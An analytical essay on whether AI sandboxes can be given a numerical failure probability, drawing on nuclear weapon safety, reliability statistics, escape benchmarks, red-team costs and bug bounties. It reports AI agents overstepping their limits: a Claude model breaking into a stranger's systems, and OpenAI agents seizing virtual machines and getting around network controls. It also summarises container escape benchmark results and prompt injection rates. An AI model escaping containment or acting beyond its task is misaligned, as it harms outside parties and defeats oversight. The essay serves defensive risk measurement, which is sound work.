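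An evaluation can fail safely by ending the run, just as a weapon can fail safely in an accident. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but a second misconfiguration had disabled the command for giving up. During the run, it tried to give up seven more times and also broke into a stranger's systems.

Anthropic later replayed a different incident with a working exit command and a promise of no penalty for using it. When restarted from the point where it found its target gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. When restarted from a later point, where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The exit command is a little like a weak link in a nuclear weapon, in that it protects best if it acts before anything else has gone wrong.

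### What production settings change

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often its models attack infrastructure outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. It found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers get. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and "can fall" does not specify how often the reduction is that large.

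A 100-fold reduction is impressive, but it lowers only the chance that a model tries to get out, and in a big enough test a few attempts may be all it takes. If 700 of 20,000 agents attack, a 100-fold reduction leaves seven on average. If those agents acted independently, the chance that none would attack is

e^-7 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. The real agents influenced one another, so the result could be much better than this. With so few willing agents at the start, the message board might never have attracted a crowd. It could also be worse, if one agent's success drew in hundreds of others.

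In any case, the production settings would not have been on during an evaluation like this one.

### Controls that fail together

OpenAI's main security lesson was that each goal needs several overlapping controls that work independently, and that no single control should be assumed to be fully robust. The controls should cover prevention, detection and mitigation, so that an agent has to defeat all of them together.

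On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so the second layer worked after the first had failed. But the agent then got around those controls through the shared internal service. A flaw in that service was a common cause of failure, because it could weaken the network boundary for every sandbox that relied on the service.

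The alert on 27 June reached people who could have stopped the evaluation, but they decided not to. This was a failure of detection, yet a calculation that multiplied the chance of a breach by the chance of no alarm would have counted it as a success for the monitoring system.

OpenAI also warns that showing once that a boundary holds isn't enough, because several small and seemingly unrelated changes can open a gap within days. Repairs change the system too. OpenAI had rebuilt the service by the time agents got through it again on 8 July, so a failure rate measured in June would have described the earlier version.

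## Does a failure probability make sense for a system that looks for a way out?

The most serious objection to giving sandboxes a nuclear-style failure probability is that an AI agent can examine its sandbox, try something, learn from the failure and try again. Weapons engineers can rely on a strong link because a fire could produce the pattern that opens it only by chance. A person who knows the pattern and can send it will open the same switch on the first try.

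### What 100,000 attempts do

Suppose that an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one escape in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 10^-6)^n

If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100,000 attempts is about 9.5%. One in a million is a strict limit for a warhead partly because accidents are rare, with 32 between 1950 and 1980. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a single set of experiments. Most runs contain no escape attempts, but one run can contain many.

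Even a small chance of success per attempt adds up quickly when an attacker can keep trying. Alderson, in a blog post about the 2026 incidents, cites a benchmark in which prompt injection succeeded against the best model 2% of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 1 in 740 chance of success, and an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 500 attempts.

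The assumption that attempts are independent suits dice better than software. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, consider an attacker who guesses passwords at random without repeating any. With a million possible passwords, the first guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. After 999,000 failures, the next guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance, because the failures have ruled out all but 1,000 passwords.

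A sandbox may also have a fixed flaw, which either exists or does not. Let q be the probability that it exists and f the chance that one attempt finds it if it does. The chance of at least one escape is then

q × [1 − (1 − f)^n]

The last column below assumes that q is 1% and f is 1 in 10,000, so all three cases start at one in a million.

| Attempts | Independent attempts | Guessing without repeats | Possible fixed flaw |
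|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 100% | 1.0% |

A test of a thousand attempts could not distinguish these cases, but after a million attempts the chance of an escape ranges from 1% to certainty, depending on the case. The chance levels off at 1% if the flaw is fixed, because repeated attempts cannot create a flaw.

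The fixed flaw is much worse in the expected number of escapes. If agents share what they find and nobody repairs the flaw, every attempt after the first success also succeeds. The expected number of escapes in 100,000 attempts is then about 900, compared with 0.1 if the attempts are independent. Littlewood and colleagues anticipated such clusters, noting that some vulnerabilities make many further breaches easy after the first.

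### Frequency and degree of belief

The two probabilities in the fixed-flaw example mean different things. The 1 in 10,000 is a frequency. If an agent made many attempts on a flawed sandbox, about 1 in 10,000 of them would find the flaw. The 1% is a degree of belief. The developer's sandbox either has the flaw or doesn't, and 1% is how confident the developer should be, given the evidence, that it does.

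Degrees of belief depend on who holds them. Littlewood and colleagues note that the owner of a system may know its weaknesses but not what the attacker will try next, while the attacker knows what she will try but not whether it will work. So the two can assign different probabilities to the same breach without either making a mistake. Littlewood and colleagues think degrees of belief suit security particularly well and are no less scientific than long-run frequencies.

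Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to state both a failure rate and the confidence that the rate is correct. Being 95% confident means expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. A nuclear safety figure also needs both, since a warhead may have a design error nobody has noticed. So it would be unfair to reject a sandbox figure merely because it includes a degree of belief.

The bigger problem is that the figure quickly goes out of date. Jet fuel burns no hotter than it did in 1968, but the agents inside a sandbox change with every new model. Suppose again that there is a 1% chance of a flaw, and that an older model would find it only once in 10 million attempts. The escape rate is then 1 in a billion per attempt. If a newer model finds the flaw once in 1,000 attempts, the rate rises to 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times higher, even though the sandbox hasn't changed.

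The older model's record would give almost no warning. After 100,000 attempts without an escape, the developer should lower the estimated probability of a flaw only from 1% to about 0.99%, because that model would probably have missed a flaw even if there was one. The developer therefore has to estimate a sandbox's failure probability for the specific model inside, and do it again for the next one.

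### Attackers who choose their moment

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) make the general case against treating an attacker like a natural hazard. They criticize a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and the consequences. They object that the probability of success depends on how patient the attacker is. Someone who waits for a good opportunity attacks less often than someone who attacks at random, but each attack is more likely to succeed.

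The same objection applies to multiplying the chance that a model tries to escape by the chance that it succeeds when it tries. Suppose a sandbox has a usable opening in one run out of 10,000, and a model tries to escape only when it sees one, succeeding 90% of the time. The true escape rate is 9 in 100,000 runs. A developer who orders the model to try in every run will measure the same rate, because most of the attempts will fail for lack of an opening. If the developer then multiplies this rate by the observed 1 in 10,000 chance that the model tries unprompted, the result is 9 in a billion, which is 10,000 times too low even though both measurements were accurate.

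Attackers can also do research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. A defender using conventional analysis expects the attacker to choose B, spends the entire budget on B, and expects to save 540,000 lives. But an attacker who can find out beforehand whether B will work has a 40% chance of learning that it won't, and will then turn to A. Splitting the budget between the two would save an expected 576,000 lives. A developer is in a similar position if an agent can safely probe one layer of a sandbox before committing itself, so hardening only the layer that seems most likely to fail may be a poor choice.

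The agency that oversees American nuclear weapons received similar advice about protecting its own sites. Congress had asked whether probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that includes event trees, could improve their security. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons* (2011) advised against using it to design security "at this time", mainly because there was no comprehensive analytical basis for determining which strategies an adversary might use or how likely each was to succeed. The report still recommended some of the method's tools, along with more imaginative attack scenarios.

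Other analysts think the remedy is a better model of the attacker. Rios and Rios Insua trace Brown and Cox's dispute with the defenders of event trees. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism Risk*, distinguish treating the attacker's choice as one more uncertainty for the defender from modeling it as a decision the attacker makes.

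Brown and Cox accept that such modelling is possible. They suggest that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker may learn should consider a range of attack probabilities and choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. This helps a developer choose between two sandboxes, but it doesn't produce a single failure probability for either.

### Effort in place of time

Littlewood and colleagues proposed to keep the mathematics of reliability and change the unit. A computer can run for years without a breach because nobody has attacked it, so they replaced time with the attacker's effort, which can include money, hours, skill and practice on a different system. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security of the system is the function

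R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e. An AI developer could measure much of this effort in computing cost, which it has to track anyway.

Reliability engineers often assume a constant failure rate, which means a device that has survived a thousand hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that this would hold for attackers. Attackers try their best ideas first, which makes success less likely as the attack goes on, but they also learn, which makes it more likely. These effects might roughly cancel out, but nobody knew. A constant rate would also mean that many small attacks were equivalent to one large attack with the same total effort. This is hard to believe of AI agents, since a thousand ten-minute runs may never get as far as one week-long run.

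They also asked whether R(e) must fall to zero, which would mean that unlimited effort guarantees a breach. It doesn't have to if there may be no flaw to find. In the fixed-flaw example above, R(e) levels off at 99%.

Experiments soon supplied some data. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, ran two experiments on how to measure effort and reward. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, divided attacks into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system and rarely succeed. In the second, standard phase, they use known methods and succeed much more often. When those run out, they have to invent new ones, and success becomes rare again. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, which is what a constant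 rate produces. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional reliability methods might apply.

This is encouraging, but it covers the least worrying part of the problem. According to a companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), the attackers in one such experiment were undergraduates. They must have broken in repeatedly, because the experiment measured the times between breaches. A developer worried about zero-days needs to know about the innovative phase, where successes were expected to be rare. In *An Attempt to Quantitative Modelling of Behavioural Security*, Jonsson, Andersson and Asmussen call non-constant rates the normal case in security and doubt that a simple time variable can describe an attack that involves planning.

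Littlewood and colleagues recommended starting with systems that have modest security requirements, because only those would be breached often enough to study. Effort-based measurement might therefore support a claim that a sandbox withstands a given model with a given budget nine times out of ten. Like any other kind of testing, it has trouble demonstrating a failure probability as low as one in a million.

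### What cryptographers can promise

Cryptographers routinely quantify the security of systems under intelligent attack. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tested a billion billion keys per second for ten years would have about a one in a trillion chance of finding the right one. The attacker's intelligence makes no difference as long as no method is better than guessing. Littlewood and colleagues noted that people already judged encryption informally by comparing the effort needed to read the data with its value to the attacker.

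For public-key encryption, the corresponding condition is a hardness assumption, the belief that nobody can solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently. These beliefs can change. In early July 2022 NIST, the American standards agency, named the encryption scheme SIKE as one of four candidates for further study as a defence against quantum computers. At the end of that month Castryck and Decru published *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2022). SIDH is the key-exchange method on which SIKE is built, and their attack broke the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor.

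SIKE was as weak in June 2022 as in August, but by August people had learned how to break it. A cryptographer who thinks there is a 1% chance that attackers will find a practical shortcut should put the chance of a break at about 1%, even if the calculation that assumes no shortcut gives one in a trillion.

So an intelligent attacker does not by itself make a numerical claim meaningless. But a hardness assumption is a short, public statement that mathematicians can spend decades trying to disprove. A typical sandbox depends on a kernel, a hypervisor, network rules and the people who configure them, and its designers have no comparable problem whose difficulty would guarantee that all of these work as intended.

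### How nuclear weapons handle deliberate misuse

People might also deliberately misuse nuclear weapons, and the United States does not rely on the Walske criteria to address that risk. Weaver separates safety from use control, which covers the devices and procedures that let authorised people use a weapon promptly while preventing or delaying use by anyone else. Specialists at the 2012 workshop were fairly relaxed about safety but far more concerned about threats to security, particularly cyber security and use control.

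The Department of Energy renewed its main order on nuclear weapon surety in August 2026. The order repeats the Walske limits under detonation safety. It assigns unauthorised acts without malice to safety, and deliberate, malevolent ones to use control. The public text gives no probability for use control. Instead, a classified attachment specifies delay times for the equipment, as a minimum requirement and a more ambitious goal.

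The public one-point safety limit seems to apply whether the explosive is set off by accident or on purpose, because the limit does not depend on the cause. But it covers only a detonation that starts at one point in the explosive, not the chance that someone will defeat the use controls.

The numerical requirement for deliberate misuse is therefore secret, and it is expressed as a length of time. This delay is close to the effort measure that Littlewood and colleagues had in mind, because it measures how long a barrier holds up an adversary. A delay is useful only if somebody can intervene before it ends. Likewise, a sandbox that reliably holds a given model for two hours may be good enough if staff always notice the escape attempt and stop the run within one hour.

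A companion order, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), requires officials to periodically reassess the protections in light of new threats and technology. The department thus expects protections against people to become outdated even when the weapon hasn't changed.

### Which failures suit which number

The adversary objection rules out a fixed failure rate per escape attempt. The rate changes with the model, the attempts are not independent, and an agent skilled enough to defeat one layer is more likely to defeat the next. Alderson goes further, saying that a fix that works 99.99% of the time is still a vulnerability. That is a good standard for repairing a known flaw. But Alderson also accepts that no whole system is completely secure, and a probability is still useful for flaws that nobody has found yet.

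The objection is much weaker for open paths, which were involved in all four of Anthropic's incidents. A misconfiguration is an accident, and Littlewood and colleagues considered accidental breaches the easiest kind to model with ordinary reliability methods. A developer could set a limit on how often a test environment has an unintended connection, and audit a random sample of environments to check it. To be safe, the developer should assume that an agent will use any connection it has, much as weapons engineers assume that stray electricity is present outside the barrier. Improvements in AI models would then not affect the limit.

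Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the nuclear and financial industries define a "design basis threat", the worst attack that a system has to withstand. An AI developer could do the same for escapes. It might claim 95% confidence that a particular model, with a million dollars' worth of computing, could not get out of a particular sandbox. This is a much weaker claim than a one-in-a-million failure probability, and it would no longer apply once the model or the sandbox changed. But an outside tester with a million dollars could try to prove it wrong.

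## Could red-team escape rates supply the number?

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before anyone hostile does. A sandbox's red-team escape rate is the share of deliberate escape attempts, by a model or a human tester, that succeed. If the sandbox is good, the rate may be zero, and the developer then has to decide how small an escape probability that result supports.

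### The rule of three

As with tests of warhead parts, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would turn up only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

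p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To claim an escape rate of at most one in a million, a developer needs 3 million attempts without an escape, and to claim one in a billion it needs 3 billion. The approximation is poor for very small samples. After five failed attempts, it gives an upper limit of 60%, while the exact limit is 45%.

If one attempt succeeds, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4.7 million attempts to claim one in a million. In practice, the developer would repair the flaw first. The repaired sandbox is a different system, so strictly speaking the earlier attempts don't count toward its record.

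### Why testing alone was not enough for aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Showing a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 of them. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical test could establish such rates in a practical length of time. They also considered running several separately written programs side by side, so that each could have a higher failure rate. Engineers would then have to show that the programs fail independently, which takes about as much testing as the original claim. Showing that a warhead's strong links fail independently poses the same difficulty.

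Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. They worked in hours of operation, but the argument also works for attempts. Suppose that before the test every value of p seemed equally likely. After n clean attempts, the probability that the next m are clean too is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

A sandbox that has survived n escape attempts has roughly an even chance of surviving another n. For 99% confidence, the prediction can cover only about n/100 further attempts. A developer with 100,000 clean runs in a year could be that confident about the next 1,000 runs, which is less than four days of testing at the same rate.

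An engineer who already has good reasons to expect a very low failure rate can claim a lower rate than the tests alone would support, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the tests. The melting points of weak links give weapons engineers such reasons.

### Eighteen planted weaknesses

SandboxEscapeBench, the British test that puts each container inside a hardened virtual machine, was the first benchmark designed to measure escapes systematically. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks, each with a known weakness planted in it. Four of the weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the software that runs a container, and six are in the kernel. The model gets a command line inside the container and has to read a line of text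 hidden outside it. It is told to escape, but not which weakness is present. The test doesn't monitor for intruders, so the model doesn't have to avoid detection.

Each model had five runs at each task, or 90 in all. The early models could use up to 2.5 million tokens per run (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The best of them succeeded in about half their runs overall. They succeeded in every run on the six easiest tasks, which would take an expert less than half an hour to solve, and in about 40% of runs on the middle group.

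Marchand and colleagues also say that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded on 56% of "samples", a word they otherwise use for runs. This figure must count tasks, because their full results show that the model solved ten of the 18 tasks at least once. It succeeded in 44 runs, which is 49% of the 90 planned runs, the figure in their main text, or 52% of the 84 runs that their results table appears to include.

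| Model | Tokens allowed per run | Tasks solved at least once | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 9 of 18 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 10 of 18 | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 15 of 18 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 14 of 18 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 14 of 18 | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 18 of 18 | 84% |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once, so the benchmark was saturated within five months of Opus 4.5's release. But the jump from 56% to 100% exaggerates the difference between the two models, since Mythos Preview could use 40 times as many tokens. A fairer comparison is among the models with the same token budget, where Mythos Preview succeeded in 84% of runs and the three others in 64% to 68%.

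The "solved at least once" rate also rises with the number of runs. A model that succeeds in 20% of runs at a task has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five runs. Both measures are useful to a developer, but they shouldn't be compared with each other.

Mythos Preview crashed its own sandbox in all 14 of its failed runs. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. That is reasonable, but it means the 84% may reflect careless attacks more than any limit on the model's skill.

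The designers' difficulty ratings predicted success only roughly. Mythos Preview succeeded in 87% of runs on the tasks they rated hardest, but in only 30% on tasks one level below. That lower level had just two tasks, so the choice of tasks may explain the result. Still, a developer who ranks its barriers by how long they would delay a human expert could easily get the order wrong for a model.

### What a low escape rate can hide

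Each tenfold increase in the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For some tasks, nearly all the successful runs used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the model had to do a minimum amount of work to succeed. Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of successes at a given budget doesn't rule out a weakness.

They also told two models which weakness was present. With small budgets, the hint made both much quicker. With larger budgets, Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks roughly doubled, while GPT-5 barely improved. An agent that gets a useful message from another agent, as OpenAI's agents did in July, has in effect received a hint, so a rate measured on isolated agents may underestimate the rate for agents that can communicate.

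A model can also score badly because it stops trying. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suspect that a change in training weakened its skills as an agent. But in 92% of the failures they examined, GPT-5.2 gave up before its budget ran out, and about 46% of its runs contained some form of refusal. Its low success rate is therefore poor evidence that the containers were strong. A red team has to check that the model kept trying before it treats a low escape rate as evidence of containment.

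While building the benchmark, the designers discovered four unintended routes to the hidden text when models used them, and then closed all four. UK AISI takes this as a sign that gaps appear easily even in the work of security-conscious teams. These four routes may be more informative to a developer than the 18 planted ones because they were accidental.

### From a planted weakness to a real sandbox

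Marchand and colleagues caution that their results "should not be interpreted as end-to-end compromise likelihood in defended production environments." A real escape needs a weakness that nobody planted:

P(escape) = P(usable weakness) × P(model tries | weakness) × P(success | it tries)

The benchmark sets the first term to 1, and its instructions are meant to do the same for the second, so it measures only the last. That term averaged 84% for Mythos Preview, so a better model could raise it by a factor of at most 1.2. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is in the first term, the chance that a container has a weakness like the planted ones. If that chance were one in 1,000, an agent that tried to escape would get out of a randomly chosen container slightly less than once in 1,000 runs. If it were one in a million, the escape rate would be a thousand times lower, but the benchmark score would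 be the same.

For undiscovered flaws, the first term also depends on the model, because a flaw is usable only if the model can find it. The benchmark can't measure that ability, since every task has a known solution.

### A network with no planted route

The institute's next major test came closer to that case. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one more run cut short by an unrelated fault.

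The reasoning behind the rule of three also gives a lower limit on the success rate when every run succeeds. Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% lower limit of about 78%, and 11 in 11 give about 76%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 runs, its zero successes would give an upper limit of 22%. The success rate therefore probably rose from less than a quarter to more than three quarters between one model and its successor. A developer who had measured only the older model would have seen no sign of this increase in the data.

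The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Expert judgment is therefore a weak basis for adjusting a measured rate to allow for next year's models.

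Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the attacker. The models' safeguards were off, no person or AI system responded to the attack, and one standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked security updates from September onwards. A configuration mistake gave the models access to internal systems at the start, though they had no login credentials.

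The lack of internet access and human help also limited the models. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human partner might improve them.

Breaking into a network is different from escaping a sandbox. The models in Zero Energy started on a machine that could already reach the systems they were supposed to attack, whereas a sandbox is meant to leave a model with almost nothing to reach. Nothing in the results suggests that the models left the simulation. The results still matter for sandboxes because both Astra models did original security research to break into the network, and a model that can do this may also find flaws that a sandbox's designers don't know about. A benchmark based on planted weaknesses would not count the discovery of such flaws.

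### The price of a clean record

Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These costs give a rough price for applying the rule of three. If an attempt on a sandbox cost $168, it would cost about $500,000 to run the 3,000 attempts that, with no escapes, would support a limit of 1 in 1,000. A limit of one in a million would cost about $500 million, and one in a billion about $500 billion. The attempts for one in a million would take about 5,300 years if run one after another, or a little over six months with 10,000 agents working in parallel.

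Half a billion dollars is a lot for one test, but the largest developers could afford it. The weapons laboratories didn't have that option, because they could never have built enough parts to test. The result would be of limited use, however, because a new model could make it obsolete within six months, and attempts on identical copies of one sandbox can't measure how often engineers misconfigure sandboxes.

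### Forecasting from smaller samples

A less demanding approach is to learn from failed attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the partial randomness of a model's answers. A prompt that usually gets a refusal might get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. The paper calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability and studies how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases.

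Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes, with some support from the statistics of extreme values, that

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten highest probabilities in a small test and then extend the curve to larger n. Each tenfold increase in n divides −ln Q(n) by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is two.

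| Number of prompts | Highest expected probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

The forecast shows that 100,000 prompts probably include one that draws a harmful answer about a tenth of the time. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answer and might conclude that the model was safe.

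Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

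The errors were smaller on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying important data to outside systems. Copying data out is close to what a sandbox should prevent, but a model's choice between two written answers may not predict what it will do with a command line.

The method would be hard to apply to a good sandbox. Testers can calculate the probability of a short, fixed answer directly from the model, however small that probability is. But an escape can take dozens of commands, so they would have to repeat each task many times and count the successes. With 100 repeats, they would usually miss any probability well below 1%. With a good sandbox, nearly every count would be zero, so they would have no curve to fit. Repeating 1,000 tasks 100 times each at $168 a run would also cost about $17 million.

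Even with usable data, the forecast would apply only to conditions like those tested. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, and they assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. A new model breaks this assumption, as does an agent that changes its plan after each failure. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, which would be just enough to get from 3,000 runs to 3 million. But if a forecast of one in a million were off by up to a factor of 50 in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 million.

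Engineers who simulate rare failures often use a different method called splitting, which may suit sandboxes better. They divide the path to failure into stages, save the runs that reach each stage, and restart many copies from there. If one run in 100 gets through each of three stages, the overall chance is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

and a few thousand restarts can give a usable estimate. The testers don't have to assume that the stages are independent, because each restart begins from a state that an agent really reached. Anthropic's replays of its incidents worked in a similar way, though their purpose was to study the model's choices. The method fails if no run gets through an early stage, or if there is a route that avoids the stages altogether.

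### The rate that a red team can supply

Red-teaming can estimate the probability that a particular model, trying to escape with a stated budget, gets out of a particular version of a sandbox. With a few thousand attempts, a developer could support an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on that probability. Weapons engineers accept the same figure for a single strong link, and they too combine two barriers to reach one in a million.

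A red team could do the same by testing the layers separately. It would make 3,000 attempts on the container, then start another 3,000 agents outside the container but inside the virtual machine. If none got out, the escape rate for each layer would have a 95% upper limit of 1 in 1,000. Both limits would hold with at least 90% confidence, and their product is one in a million. At $168 an attempt, the test would cost about $1 million. According to Mathur, the institute plans a comparable test for the next version of Zero Energy, with one starting position outside the network and one inside.

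This shortcut works only if the agents in the second group are as dangerous as an agent that had really broken out of the container. The testers should therefore give them whatever such an agent would have learned on the way, and probably a larger budget. The product also covers only escapes that go through both layers in turn. A team that attacked the container and the virtual machine separately could have missed the shared service at OpenAI.

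Red teams usually attack a copy carefully set up for the test, so their results leave out the misconfigurations behind Anthropic's incidents. If a red team does the random audits of test environments, it can cover these too. The rule of three then applies to environments instead of attempts. If the team checks 300 environments and finds no opening, and would have found any that existed, at most about 1% of the developer's environments are open.

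## Could bug bounties supply it?

A bug bounty is a public offer to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The company lists the systems and kinds of flaw that qualify, sets a reward for each, and normally pays only the first person to report a given flaw. Bounty hunters who find nothing are not paid, whereas a red team is paid whether or not it gets in. This makes bounties cheap, but it also means the company rarely learns how many people tried. It does learn a price at which somebody was willing to find a flaw and report it.

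### Current prices for an escape

Google (2024) opened its kvmCTF programme to pay for reports of flaws in KVM, the part of Linux that lets one machine run many virtual machines. A full escape earns $250,000, and partial breaches earn $10,000 to $100,000. Google paid the top reward in 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). It also paid $250,000 rewards in 2025 for attacks that fully escaped the Chrome browser's sandbox, as SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports.

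Two recent bounties covered sandboxes built for code that AI writes. Vercel (2026), a cloud company, offered up to $50,000 per report and $1 million in total over two weeks in August. Pydantic, a software company, offered $5,000 for escaping its sandbox, Monty, and someone won it in less than 48 hours. Pydantic then repaired the sandbox and doubled the reward, and nobody escaped in the second round, according to its *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*. The prices from Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026) and the organiser, Zero Day Initiative (2026).

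| Target | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KVM, full escape from a virtual machine | $250,000 | paid, July 2026 |
| Chrome, full chain of flaws | up to $250,000 | paid, 2025 |
| VMware ESXi, reaching other customers | $200,000 | paid, May 2026 |
| Microsoft Edge, sandbox escape | $175,000 | paid, May 2026 |
| Nvidia's container toolkit | $50,000 | paid, May 2026 |
| Vercel Sandbox | up to $50,000 | paid, 2026 |
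| Monty, first round | $5,000 | paid within 48 hours |
| Monty, second round | $10,000 | unclaimed |

No leading AI developer appears to have offered a public reward for escaping the sandboxes where it tests its models. OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bounty in March. It covers hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, and breaches of account and platform integrity, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*. OpenAI also pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past its models' biological safeguards.

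Outsiders have nonetheless found a flaw in the sandbox of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Zero Day Initiative published its notice, *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026), in April, two months after reporting the flaw to OpenAI.

### What an unclaimed reward implies

In the early 2000s the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by the market price of a new flaw in it. If a company offers $100,000 for a flaw and somebody claims the reward, finding the flaw presumably cost that person less than $100,000. If nobody claims the reward within a year, finding a flaw probably costs more. A company could raise the reward until somebody claimed it, and publish the highest unclaimed amount as a lower limit on the cost of finding a flaw.

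The lower limit is weaker than it looks, because hunters don't spend $1 million looking for a $1 million reward. If they believe there is a 10% chance that the sandbox has a flaw they could find, the reward is worth $100,000 to all of them together. If they care only about money, they should spend no more than that in total.

Hunters may spend even less. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models a race between hunters and criminals to find the same flaws. In this model, an expert hunter spends half of the expected reward on effort, which would make the total $50,000. A sandbox with a better reputation attracts less effort for the same reward. But hunters also work for recognition, which raises the total.

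### From effort to probability

The reward therefore has to be converted into an amount of effort before it can say anything about probability. Let E be the total effort that hunters have spent without success, in dollars, and suppose that they find flaws at a constant rate r per dollar. The chance that they find none is

e^(−rE)

By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on r is about 3/E. An agent inside the sandbox that spends an amount x then has a chance of escape of at most

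1 − e^(−3x/E)

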